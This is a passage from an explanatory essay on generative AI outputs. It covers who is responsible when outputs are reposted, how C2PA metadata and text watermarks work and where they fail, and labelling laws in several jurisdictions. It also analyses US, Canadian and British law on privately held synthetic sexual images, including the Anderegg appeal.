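Model files can return in the same way. Civitai, a website that hosted most of the files Hawkins and colleagues found, removed models of real people in May 2025. Medeiros and colleagues found that discussion of such resources on 4chan rose briefly in July and August, and one user wrote that people had been forced to make new ones privately. The timing suggests that some of the activity moved, but it doesn't show how much stopped.

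Removal still helps, because a chat that survives in an archive but no longer appears in search results will reach far fewer people. H therefore depends on how many people see an output before its removal, and who they are. Deleting the video cannot undo decisions that the mayor's employer or voters made after seeing it.

This asymmetry is a reason for caution when p and H are uncertain. A provider can relax an overly strict rule next month, and most of its users will have lost little by waiting, but it cannot recall outputs that have spread under an overly permissive one. Caution also has a drawback, because an overly strict rule can last for years if nobody revisits it.

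### Who answers for reposting

Suppose the requester sends the mayor's video to one colleague as a joke, and the colleague sends it to a newspaper as genuine. The colleague is responsible for choosing to deceive people. The requester may also be partly responsible, depending on what he could foresee and what he did about it. He was careless if he sent an unlabelled video to someone who hated the mayor, but he is much less to blame if he clearly marked it as fake and the colleague cut out the warning. One person's guilt doesn't reduce the other's, because blame is not a fixed amount that they divide.

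Taken too far, this would make it unsafe to create anything. The man with the murder story would be responsible if a stranger copied it and posted it through a frightened widow's door. A sensible limit is to expect more care as the foreseeable harm grows. A sexual deepfake of a named woman is dangerous in almost anyone else's hands, so its maker can't claim to be surprised when a friend forwards it. If a burglar steals it, the burglar is more to blame for the spread, but the maker still created the danger.

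A provider has to count reposting by strangers when it estimates pH, because the video harms the mayor's reputation in the same way whoever spreads it. Counting this risk does not make the provider to blame for the reposting, just as including theft in the price of car insurance does not make insurers responsible for the thieves.

A provider is more clearly to blame when its own choices exposed the outputs, such as leaving a database without a password. A Grok user who emailed himself a link had no reason to think he was publishing anything. OpenAI's case is harder to judge because its users had ticked a box. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, takes the case as evidence that such choices are hard to design well, and OpenAI concluded that the feature made accidental sharing too easy. If many people make the same mistake with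 a feature, the company can foresee further mistakes better than any user can.

Responsibility may also extend to people who neither make nor share the image. Medeiros and colleagues argue that American law applies to people who post sexual deepfakes and the platforms that host them, but not to those who teach the methods, build the tools or request the images. They favour extending liability but warn against rules so broad that they cause harm themselves. The author of a general guide to adapting image models has many innocent readers and can seldom foresee what any one of them will do. Someone who uploads a file trained on a private woman's face, with a description that hints at sexual use, has a much weaker excuse.

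## What labels and watermarks can do when an output travels

A provider can seldom tell which outputs will become public. One proposal avoids this problem by letting people generate freely, marking every output as AI-made, and enforcing the rules when someone shares it. The requester could then make the video of the mayor confessing to bribery without answering any questions. If he posted it, the platform would find the mark and could label the video or take it down.

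Marking a fake video works only if the mark is still there when the video reaches a stranger, and if knowing that the video is fake removes most of the harm. Some marks are visible, like a logo in the corner of a picture, while others are hidden and need software to read. The two main hidden kinds are signed metadata, which a company attaches to a file, and watermarks, which are part of the content.

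### How signed metadata works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for recording where a file came from. Camera makers, photo-editing software and AI companies use it. For the mayor's video, the process would run as follows:

1. The provider's software writes statements about the video, called assertions, such as that an AI system made it.
2. The software computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's data. Changing even one bit of that data produces a different hash.
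3. The software combines the assertions and the hash into a claim and signs it with the provider's secret key. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which travels with the file.
4. A viewer's software computes the hash again, compares it with the one in the manifest and checks the signature.
5. It also checks a certificate that says whose key made the signature.

The signer is normally the company that made the tool, not the person who asked for the video. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity. Certificate authorities vouch for that identity, much as they do for secure websites, and C2PA (2025) has kept an official list of trusted authorities since version 2.0 of its standard. A valid signature shows that a particular company made these statements and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the statements are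 true.

Suppose the requester's colleague forwards the video through an app that compresses it. Compression changes the file's data, so the old hash no longer matches. A checker will report the mismatch if the app keeps the manifest and find nothing if the app drops it. A screenshot carries none of the original's metadata. People can therefore lose a mark without trying to. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that files can lose their credentials when someone screenshots them, converts their format or simply saves them again.

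A watermark can help reconnect an output with its manifest if the provider has kept a copy, because software can use the watermark to find that copy. imgkey's *Hard bindings vs soft bindings* contrasts a hash, which identifies one exact file, with a watermark or visual fingerprint, which survives moderate changes.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), which summarises a technical study of C2PA, calls the standard a promising idea but advises against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. A newspaper that received the mayor's video would therefore still have to investigate it in the usual way.

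### How a text watermark works

A person who copies a chatbot's answer into an email usually leaves any metadata behind. A text watermark is copied along with the answer because it is in the choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a well-known version in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023).

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the watermarking system uses the preceding tokens to set a random number generator, which puts part of the vocabulary on a "green list". The system then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often than chance would predict. Anyone who knows how the system makes the lists can reconstruct them from the text and count the green tokens, without access to the model.

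*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the test for whether there are too many to be a coincidence:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce. The bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the green count varies in unmarked text.

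Suppose γ is 0.5 and each word is one token. An unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7. If it contains 130, z is about 4.2, a score that fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts of that length would reach by chance. A text of 20 words with 13 green ones has the same proportion, 65%, but z is only 1.3. About 13% of unmarked texts that short would have at least as many green words, so the result is almost worthless as evidence of a watermark.

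Whoever runs the detector has to choose how high z must be before it reports a watermark. Out of 10 million texts written by humans, a cutoff of 2 would wrongly flag about 230,000, and a cutoff of 4 only about 300. But the higher cutoff misses more texts that AI helped write. Suppose a writer adds 100 words from a chatbot to 100 of her own. If half of her words and 65% of the chatbot's are green, then 115 of the 200 words are green and z is only 2.1, which is below the cutoff of 4.

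A designer can make short texts easier to detect by favouring green words more strongly, but this can make the writing worse. In a 2023 experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues combined a moderate preference for green words with a generation method that seeks them out, and got an average z above 5 after 35 tokens.

### What companies use now

The best-known watermarks in use are Google DeepMind's SynthID family. For images, SynthID changes pixels in ways that viewers do not notice but a detector can recognise. Unlike a green list, the text version does not make any fixed set of words more likely. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a model often has several equally good next words and picks one at random. The watermark replaces that random pick with one that depends on a secret key and the preceding words. A detector with the key can check whether a long series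 of choices matches the key.

Google DeepMind tested the text watermark on a portion of Gemini's real traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' ratings. Critics still argue that any influence on word choice must make writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the European Union's code on marking AI content, replies that quality suffers only in very short texts, and she puts the threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150 words (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The Watermarking Era*).

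Anthropic uses a version of SynthID's text watermark in its current Claude models worldwide and adds C2PA metadata to supported files. It says the watermark is weaker when Claude has little choice of words. For example, a sentence that names Newton's most famous book has only one correct ending, and a text that Claude has only proofread contains few of Claude's own words. The murder story from earlier sections would therefore carry a stronger watermark than a list of exact chemical quantities.

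Anyone can check a file for Claude's metadata, but Anthropic gives access to its text detector only to selected organisations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers. Anthropic does not give rates of false alarms or missed texts in its explanations of the system, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight to give a positive result. The company says a positive result is not conclusive, because Claude may only have translated or edited someone else's work. A negative result proves even less, because the text may be short or heavily rewritten, or may come from another company's model, whose watermark Anthropic's key cannot detect.

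Open-weight models are the largest gap. A developer can build marking into a model it releases, but it does not control the software on a user's own computer. In practice, "mark everything" therefore means marking the outputs of cooperative companies' systems.

### Marking on creation or on exit

A provider can mark an output at creation or when it leaves the provider's service. OpenAI did both with Sora 2, a video generator launched with a sharing app in September 2025. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes C2PA metadata on every video and a visible, moving watermark on downloaded videos. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), many videos carried a moving watermark with the creator's name, and videos made from photographs of real people always had a watermark when users shared them. OpenAI closed Sora on April 26, 2026.

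Adding a visible mark only when the user shares an output suits private use. Someone who requests a fake video of a mayor already knows it is fake, so a logo moving across it wouldn't help him and might spoil his draft. A colleague who receives the video needs the warning because she may not know it is fake.

Marking outputs as they leave a service covers only the routes that the provider expects people to use. The MagicEdit leak exposed images in storage, which would have carried a watermark only if the company had added it on creation rather than at download. The most sensible arrangement is probably to add a hidden mark when an output is created and a visible one when it leaves the service. The hidden mark barely affects the requester and is already there if the output leaks by accident, while the visible one warns other people who may see it.

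In its implementation guidance, C2PA recommends creating a manifest at significant events, such as when software first makes a file or a user exports it. It advises against creating them more often, because signing takes work and a long chain of manifests is harder to check.

### Labelling laws

#### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on synthetic text, images, audio and video, whatever the user plans to do with them. It also requires visible labels from "deployers", the Act's term for people and organisations that use AI systems other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Deployers must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

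These duties began on August 2, 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until December 2 to start marking, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in June 2026. Its main requirement for providers is several layers of machine-readable marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Anthropic counted about 190 signatories in August.

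The exclusion for personal use is broad. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), finalised in July, list deepfakes that individuals spread on social media "in their personal capacity" among the uses that need no label. A consultation draft that the European Commission (2026) issued in May was stricter and included an example almost identical to the mayor's video. Under that draft, an individual who made a deepfake of the local mayor to criticise his policies and posted it on social media would have had to label it, because a public post about matters of public interest was not a purely personal activity. The final version dropped this example.

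The EU's duty to label therefore depends on whether people act professionally, not on whether they share the output. An influencer who regularly earns money from her videos has to label a deepfake even if few people watch it, while a private citizen may send an unlabelled one to a million people. Ordinary people don't need to know the rules, but audience and intention affect the harm more than income does. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

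The think tank interface asked the Commission to confirm that the personal-use exclusion does not protect people who use sexual deepfakes to coerce someone in a private chat. The May draft had said that crimes are not purely personal activities. The final version omits that sentence but says that other EU and national laws still apply, so someone exempt from the labelling duty can still be prosecuted for the threat.

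The provider's duty comes closer to depending on whether an output can escape. For a family's Christmas card with deepfakes of its members, the family needs no label, but the provider must still add a hidden mark. The European Commission allows exceptions where technical barriers or the nature of the output keep it from travelling:

- A car's navigation system may use a less robust mark if effective measures stop its output from leaving the product.
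- Strictly technical output for a limited number of a company's staff may need no mark, if the company has safeguards against foreseeable misuse.
- Scenes that a video game generates in real time may also go unmarked if nobody records them, marking is not feasible and players know that AI is involved.

An ordinary chatbot user who promises to keep an answer private would not normally qualify, since nothing stops him from copying it. It is reasonable for the law to rely on barriers that a regulator can inspect and to give no weight to a promise that nobody can check.

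#### China, California and India

China's labelling measures, which took effect on September 1, 2025, come closest to the proposal to let people generate freely but control sharing. They require hidden labels in a file's metadata and, for many kinds of content, visible labels as well. Under Article 9, a provider may give a user a file without the visible label on request, but only after making clear in its user agreement that the user is responsible for labelling. The provider must also log who received the file and keep that log for at least six months. Anyone who posts AI-made content must declare it, and platforms must check uploads for hidden labels.

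California's AI Transparency Act leaves more to the requester. It applies to providers with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio, but not text. The provider must embed a hidden disclosure, offer the requester the option of a visible one, and supply a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved the law's starting date to August 2, 2026 and, from January 1, 2027, requires large platforms to show users the provenance data found in uploads.

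India's amended rules for online intermediaries took effect on February 20, 2026. A service that lets people make synthetic audio, images or video must label the results prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent provenance data. Large social media platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. The person who requested the mayor's video would therefore receive a visible label in India even if he never posted it, while in California he could decline one.

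The rules in China and India can catch an unmarked video when it is uploaded, which the EU's rules for individuals are not designed to do. Under the AI Act, a platform that just hosts other people's content is not a deployer, and the Commission only encourages it to preserve marks and help users see them. But an uploader's declaration depends on honesty, as does a promise to keep an output private, and a public platform's checks do not reach a video shared in an encrypted group chat.

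### Which harms a mark reduces

Labels and watermarks are most useful against deception. If viewers see a clear label on the mayor's video, fewer of them will believe that he took bribes. The label may also limit how far the video spreads. According to Uuk, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that something is AI-generated.

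Incomplete marking can mislead viewers, who may come to treat unmarked videos as genuine. Suppose 100 videos of the mayor are circulating, half of them fake, and 40 of the 50 fakes carry a mark. Of the 60 unmarked videos, 10 are fake, so someone who trusts every unmarked video is wrong about one in six of them. Those 10 may also be the most harmful, since people who want to deceive voters have the strongest reason to avoid a mark. Marks are therefore more useful for warning people about videos shared carelessly or honestly than for stopping someone determined to deceive.

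A large warning can spoil a satirical joke. The AI Act requires only an appropriate, unobtrusive disclosure for deepfakes in evidently satirical, artistic or fictional works. This works if viewers can still see the disclosure in a ten-second clip cut from a programme.

A label does far less to prevent humiliation, as Kugler and Pace's study suggested. Users of the 4chan thread already know that the images are synthetic, so they would learn nothing from a label. A label might help Anna, the woman in Öhman's dilemma, convince her employer that a video is fake, but it would not stop her colleagues from watching it.

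The European Commission tells platforms to ignore any label when deciding whether content is illegal. The EU has gone beyond marking for intimate deepfakes. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports that since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent.

Labels don't make the nerve agent instructions less dangerous, because the instructions work just as well with a watermark. The landlord who asks a chatbot about a prospective tenant already knows that the answer comes from AI. He needs to know that the fraud conviction is invented, which a label of origin doesn't show. The violent story deceives nobody, so labeling it would mainly help readers who care whether a person wrote it.

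In the formula for expected harm, a mark reduces H, the added harm of publication, but not the harm that an output does in private. Suppose deception accounts for 8 of the 10 units of harm from the mayor's video, and a label prevents half of that deception. H then falls to 6. If deception accounts for only 10 of the 100 units from a sexual deepfake, the same label reduces H to 95, too little to affect whether a provider should generate the deepfake. Generating freely and marking everything is therefore a reasonable policy for the mayor's video outside an election, but a poor one for the sexual deepfake and a reckless one for the nerve agent instructions.

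### Tracing and anonymity

A mark can identify the AI system, the person who used it, or both. Anthropic says nobody can use its watermark to identify a user, an organisation or a conversation. In its reading of the law, the European Commission similarly advises providers not to process information about a creator for marking and detection. Sora's moving watermark, by contrast, could show the creator's name to every viewer.

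Marks that identify the requester would help some victims. If someone anonymously sends Anna a sexual deepfake and demands money, a mark that reads only "made with AI" doesn't identify the person threatening her, but one with an account number could give the police a suspect. Unlike the other marks, it might also deter people who would share such a video only anonymously.

The same account number would endanger a city employee who posts a satirical video about the mayor's corruption. He may have good reason to stay anonymous even if the video is lawful and clearly labelled, because the mayor could have him fired. A permanent identifier would also expose people who never chose to publish anything. If the private images in the MagicEdit database had carried their makers' names, the leak would have been worse for all of them.

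A provider can make a file traceable without putting the user's name in it. The mark would identify only the company, which would match the file to an account if a court ordered it to. OpenAI said it had internal image and audio search tools that could trace videos back to Sora with high accuracy, though tracing a video to Sora does not by itself identify who made it. China's six-month log is a version of this idea for users who ask for files without a visible label.

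Such a system protects the city employee only if courts refuse weak requests, and it helps Anna only if the provider still has the records. Deleting outputs promptly reduces the risk of a leak but destroys evidence that could identify a blackmailer. Logging only the account and a fingerprint of each file would be a better compromise than keeping the files, since someone who stole the log would not get the images. The log would still record what people made in private, so the case for keeping it is much stronger for realistic videos of real people than for short stories.

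## Constitutional protection for what people keep at home

The police may learn from a provider's log what someone made in private, but the state cannot always punish that person for it. Courts in the United States and Canada have held that their constitutions protect some material that people keep private. The leading cases concern sexual material, because few other kinds of content are illegal merely to possess. In August 2026 an American appeals court applied the older rulings to images that a man had allegedly generated on his own laptop.

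### Obscene material at home

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, with some exceptions, including obscenity. Under the Supreme Court's test, a work is obscene if it appeals to prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. States may punish people for selling such works. The murder story from earlier sections is not obscene, however gruesome, because it contains no sexual conduct.

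In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing three reels of obscene film that police had found in his home. According to LAW.co's copy of the appeals court opinion in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), Georgia claimed a right to protect the man's mind from the effects of obscenity, and the Supreme Court replied that a state has "no business" dictating what someone reads or watches alone at home.

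The justices held that the state could not act on this kind of harm in the home, though they did not find that the films did less harm there than in a cinema. Their holding is close to the two-threshold reading, on which society tolerates more harm in private. But they accepted that compelling reasons might override the right for some materials, and a government that prosecuted someone for keeping nerve agent instructions would surely cite that passage.

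The right is also narrower than a right to private use. In the early 1970s the Supreme Court held that it does not entitle anyone to buy obscene material, import it for their own use or transport it between states. A man could therefore lawfully keep a film at home even if it was illegal to sell it to him. *Stanley* clearly protects him only at home, so his protection becomes uncertain if he takes the film to another state on his laptop, even if he shows it to nobody.

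AI makes the right more useful, because someone with an open-weight model can make obscene material at home without a seller. Someone who uses a hosted system still needs a company to send the file over the internet. *Stanley* gives the company no right to supply it, and prosecutors could charge the user with receiving the file instead of possessing it.

### When a picture records a crime

American law treats sexual images of children differently if real children were used to make them. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on distributing such images, even if they were not obscene. The Court reasoned that producing them involved abuse, that they were a lasting record that hurt the children again as it circulated, and that sales gave abusers a reason to make more. It also thought the images had very little value.

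*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended this reasoning to the home, where police had found four photographs. The Supreme Court considered the case obviously different from *Stanley* because Georgia had tried to protect the owner's mind, whereas Ohio was trying to protect the victims and destroy the market. If that is right, a collector's conduct is not purely private even if he shows his photographs to nobody, because somebody abused a child before the pictures reached him and demand from collectors may lead to more abuse.

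This reasoning does not fit images that involve no child. In 1996 Congress banned pictures that merely appeared to show a minor in sexually explicit conduct, including computer-generated ones. A trade association for the adult entertainment industry challenged the ban, and the Supreme Court struck it down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The ban covered images that were not obscene, so the government relied on *Ferber*. The justices answered that *Ferber* concerned harm to the children used in production. They also rejected four other arguments:

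- **Grooming:** Offenders might use virtual images to seduce children. The justices replied that the government may not ban speech fit for adults because children might come across it.
- **Encouragement:** The images might encourage paedophiles to commit abuse. The justices found only a remote connection between the two.
- **The market:** A ban might help to eliminate the trade in real images. The justices thought that if virtual images were just as good, they would drive real ones out, since few people would risk prosecution for abusing a child when a computer would do.
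- **Proof:** Prosecutors might be unable to tell real images from virtual ones. The justices held that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech.

The ruling did not decide the status of "morphed" pictures, made by altering innocent photographs of real children, because nobody had challenged the provision covering them. The justices did observe that such pictures affect real children's interests, so the ruling gives little help to someone who uses AI to put a real child's face into a sexual image. By the same logic, a state could defend a ban on private sexual deepfakes of adults as a way to protect the person depicted rather than to control the requester's mind.

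Congress passed a narrower law in 2003. One provision bans possession of obscene images of minors, whether or not the minor exists.

### *United States v. Anderegg*

That provision led to the first major appeal about AI-generated images kept at home. Judge Lee (2026) sets out the government's allegations in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*. In October 2023 Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what appeared to be AI-generated abuse images and had explained how he made them with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Investigators linked the account to Steven Anderegg and searched his home. They say he had installed and modified Stable Diffusion on his laptop and used it to generate hundreds of realistic images of minors. The government concedes that none of the images in the charges shows a real child or can be linked to one.

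Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing the images, distributing them, transferring them to a minor and possessing them. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed. On August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal. It held the possession provision unconstitutional as applied to Anderegg's circumstances, not in every possible use. The other three charges remain.

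The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's laptop and software had reached him through interstate commerce. The judges replied that Georgia's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that the law mentions commerce mainly because Congress needs that link to legislate. The government also argued that *Stanley* covered only obscene material showing adults. The judges answered that the decision had depended on where the man kept the films, not on what they showed.

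The judges then had to decide whether Anderegg's images were more like other obscene material or more like photographs of real abuse. The government made much the same four arguments as it had in 2002. The judges thought the Supreme Court had already answered all of them in *Free Speech Coalition*. They said they had misgivings about following that decision but no power to do otherwise.

#### Grooming

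The judges accepted that abusers show sexual images to children. They cited Congress's finding that computer-generated images are as dangerous as real ones when used this way, and added that realistic virtual images may be more dangerous than the cartoons and video games of 2002. But the Supreme Court had held that the government may not prohibit speech because it makes a later crime more likely.

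The danger here comes from showing the images to a child, which the state can punish separately. Anderegg still faces such a charge. A ban on possession would let the police intervene earlier, but it would also punish people who would never show the images to anyone.

#### Normalisation

The government argued that such images may make sex with children seem normal to the person who views them. In 2002 the Supreme Court had left room for this argument if the government could show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" to abuse. The Seventh Circuit found that the government had merely repeated its old claims.

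The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. In a 2021 report, the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing abuse images had also engaged in aggravating conduct, earlier or at the same time. The figure doesn't establish what caused that conduct, and it covers only people who were caught and convicted. In 2012, the Commission reported that most research suggested viewing such material does not cause people to commit sex offences unless other risk factors are present.

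#### The market

The government also argued that banning virtual images would shrink the commercial market for real ones, and the judges repeated the Supreme Court's answer about substitutes. That answer assumes buyers will accept a substitute, but some may insist on real images, in which case AI would not end the trade. Others may start with virtual images and move on to real ones. Whether virtual images increase or reduce demand for real ones is a factual question, and the government offered too little new evidence to reopen it.

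#### Difficulty of proof

Technology has strengthened this argument most. To punish someone under *Osborne* for possessing photographs at home, prosecutors must show that the pictures involve a real child. A defendant can now plausibly reply that a computer made them. The government also feared that investigators would waste time searching for children who do not exist.

The judges found that this was the same argument the Supreme Court had rejected. Anderegg's case illustrates the objection to it, because the government admitted that his images were virtual. Convicting him would have meant punishing him to make other people's crimes easier to prove.

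A narrower law could require defendants to show that their images are synthetic, perhaps with a record of how they were generated. However, in *Free Speech Coalition*, the Supreme Court saw serious constitutional difficulties in making people prove that their speech is lawful. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home may also have no reliable record.

#### Keeping an image and making it

The surviving production charge matters more for AI than for film. Someone who owns a film has usually bought it from the people who made it, but anyone who generates an image at home has also produced it. If the state may punish the production, the right to keep the image gives little protection to the person who made it. The production charge was not part of the appeal, so the Seventh Circuit did not decide whether the Constitution protects someone who makes an obscene image and never shows it to anyone.

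The American rulings on possession and distribution fit together as follows.

| Material | Distributing it | Possessing it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene material showing adults | Punishable | Protected (*Stanley*) |
| Sexual images made with real children | Punishable (*Ferber*) | Punishable (*Osborne*) |
| Virtual images of minors that are not obscene | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) |
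| Virtual images of minors that are obscene | Punishable | Protected in the Seventh Circuit (*Anderegg*) |

Distribution therefore matters only for obscene material that involved no real child. The harm to the victim justifies punishing both possession and distribution of photographs of real abuse. The government has not shown enough harm to justify punishing either one when the images are virtual and not obscene.

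### Pressure on the American rule

Lee also wrote a concurrence, joined by one of the other two judges, asking the Supreme Court for guidance. Lee noted that AI-generated images are now almost indistinguishable from photographs of real abuse. In 2002 Justice Clarence Thomas had written that if technology ever made real cases impossible to prove, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating some lawful images. Experts cited in the concurrence say technology may have reached that point. According to one source, offenders can disguise photographs of real abuse as computer-generated images.

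Older figures give little idea of the burden on the police. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), from the association of state attorneys general (NAAG), says that the national reporting centre received about 36.2 million reports of online child exploitation in 2023 and flagged only about 4,700 of them as involving generative AI. But realistic image generators had been widely available for little more than a year.

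The concurrence also raised an argument that the government had not made. Researchers had found hundreds of images of real abuse in a major dataset for training image generators. If demand for AI-generated images makes people seek out more images of real abuse for training, the generated images could support the market that Ohio wanted to destroy.

This would be a strong argument against someone who trains a model on abuse images or pays for such a model. It is weaker against someone who runs an existing model, since generating another image requires no new photographs. A court would also need to know how much the model's ability to produce such images depends on the illegal part of its training data. The concurrence acknowledged that the record in Anderegg's case contained too little information to resolve these issues.

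Commentators have also called on the Supreme Court to act. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the scale of AI-generated abuse material at least warrants reconsidering the reasons behind the 2002 decision. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, wants the Court to clarify the law. The government ordinarily had 90 days, until November 23, 2026, to request review, but a justice can extend that deadline by up to 60 days, so the Court could still take the case.

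Another defendant, Eddie Seaton, had already asked the Supreme Court to consider the 2003 law. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Hall and Carpenter (2026) sought review of his conviction over a hand-drawn cartoon image on his computer. They cite a different provision, which covers possession with intent to distribute, so his case would be a poor test of the right to keep an image for oneself.

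### Canada's exception for private creations

Canadian law allows a ban on possessing some virtual images but protects certain private creations. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sharpe* (2001). Prosecutors had charged John Robin Sharpe with possessing what Canadian law then called child pornography, and two of the charges alleged that he intended to distribute or sell it. The offence covered images of imaginary children, as well as writing that advocated sexual crimes against children. Lower courts had held that the ban on simple possession was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court restored the ban, with two exceptions, and sent the charges back for trial.

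Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms permits limits on free expression if the government can justify them. The six judges in the majority required only a "reasoned apprehension of harm" to children from possession, not scientific proof. They accepted that the material can distort users' beliefs, fuel fantasies that incite some users to offend, and help abusers groom victims. They added that some of it is made by abusing real children, and that banning possession may shrink the market.

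A year later, the US Supreme Court rejected very similar arguments about grooming, encouragement and the market. The two courts disagreed more about how much evidence a government needs than about how virtual images might cause harm. Lawmakers setting a harm threshold therefore have to decide both how much harm justifies a ban and how sure they must be that it will occur.

The Canadian majority still thought the ban went too far in two situations:

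1. A person alone creates a written work or picture and keeps it solely for personal use.
2. A person makes or appears in a recording of lawful sexual activity and keeps it solely for private use.

A teenager's diary could fall under the first exception, and a teenage couple's photographs of themselves under the second. Both exceptions cover making the material as well as keeping it, but neither applies if the person has any purpose other than private possession.

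The majority said that in these situations the ban restricts expression "where it borders on thought". This resembles the moral argument that private writing is a form of thinking, but the judges did not treat such thinking as absolutely free. They weighed its value against a risk to children that they considered low. Criminal Law Notebook's *Child Pornography Private Use Defence* quotes a 2022 Saskatchewan appeal judgment in which the judge accepted that private creations can still distort thinking and fuel fantasies. The judge said the value of the expression outweighs this harm, largely because the work is self-created and stays completely private.

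Three members of the Supreme Court of Canada would have upheld the whole ban. They argued that such material violates children's dignity and equality whether or not anyone distributes it. They added that any harmful effect on the user's attitudes occurs in private. Their argument, like Öhman's objection to sexual deepfakes, concerns the standing of a whole group, but they thought it could justify punishing someone for a work only he had seen.

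### Does someone who uses AI create an image alone?

No Canadian appeal court appears to have decided whether an AI-generated image can qualify for the first exception. Childlight's *Legal challenges in tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material within Canada* (2025) reports that the Criminal Code has no specific ban on AI-generated abuse material and that the exception for personal use remains. The University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas Canada* (2026) notes that Canada's Supreme Court expressed alarm about such material in 2025, but that remark does not settle what "alone" means.

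Criminal Law Notebook quotes a passage of *Sharpe* that describes a work "confined to a single person in its creation, possession and intended audience". This could mean that no other person may take part. A model on a home computer would then be a tool, like a camera or a drawing program, and its user would be working alone. This reading fits the majority's concern about risk, since nobody else has a copy to pass on.

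A prosecutor could reply that the exception protects a person's own thoughts, and that the model chose most of the details. A judge who accepted this might ask how much the user had contributed. But the law would then be most lenient towards the users who put in the most effort, since an image reworked for hours would have a better claim to protection than one made in seconds.

The balance of value and risk may also have changed since 2001. Nobody would mistake most private drawings for evidence of a crime, but a realistic AI-generated image could pass for a photograph of real abuse if it leaked, and the police might then search for a victim. A judge could decide that such an image does not pose the low risk that justified the exception, even if its maker worked alone.

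A more basic problem with hosted systems is that the provider generates the image and may keep a copy, so the requester does not hold it alone. Canadian courts have allowed some flexibility about privacy, and Criminal Law Notebook cites an Ontario appeal under which private use can include giving material to someone for safe-keeping. Applying that to a company that also made the image would be a considerable stretch. The exception is therefore more likely to protect someone who uses an open-weight model at home, where a provider's safeguards cannot stop them.

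### Britain's possession offences

British law has no general exception for material that people keep at home or make for themselves. The Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 makes it an offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess an extreme pornographic image. Such an image must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and must realistically show one of several listed acts, including acts that threaten a person's life. A reasonable person must think the people in it are real, but they don't have to be, so the offence can cover a convincing AI-generated video.

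The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 created a separate offence of possessing a prohibited image of a child. It covers drawings, cartoons and other images that do not look like photographs, and it expressly includes images of imaginary children. Older laws ban making or possessing indecent "pseudo-photographs" of children, images that look like photographs however they were made. Anderegg's alleged images would probably count as pseudo-photographs, and keeping them at home would not protect him.

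The 2008 and 2009 Acts provide defences for people who had a legitimate reason to possess the image, who had not seen it and had no cause to suspect what it was, or who received it unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A person who took part in the acts shown in an extreme image may also have a defence if nobody suffered harm without consent. But making an image for oneself, without ever intending to show it to anyone, is not a defence.

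Because these laws depend on how an image looks, a prosecutor need not identify a child or prove that one exists. This largely avoids the problem of proof that worried the judges in *Anderegg*. It also means the state can imprison someone for an image even if it does not record a crime and no one else has seen it.

Britain also introduced the extreme pornography offence on limited evidence. In its 2005 consultation, the Home Office explained that laws against publishers could not control material on foreign websites. It conceded that it lacked the evidence to draw definite conclusions about the long-term effects on viewers. American and Canadian judges can strike down a law that violates constitutional rights, but British judges can only declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with human rights.

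### The same image under three laws

Suppose someone uses an open-weight model at home to make a realistic, obscene image of a minor who does not exist, and shows it to nobody. The countries' rules for this case differ as follows.

| | Keeping the image | Making the image | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Seventh Circuit) | Protected | Open to prosecution, and not yet settled on appeal | The home, and the absence of a real victim |
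| Canada | Protected if the user made it "alone" | Protected on the same condition | Closeness to private thought, weighed against the risk to children |
| England and Wales | An offence | An offence | How the image looks |

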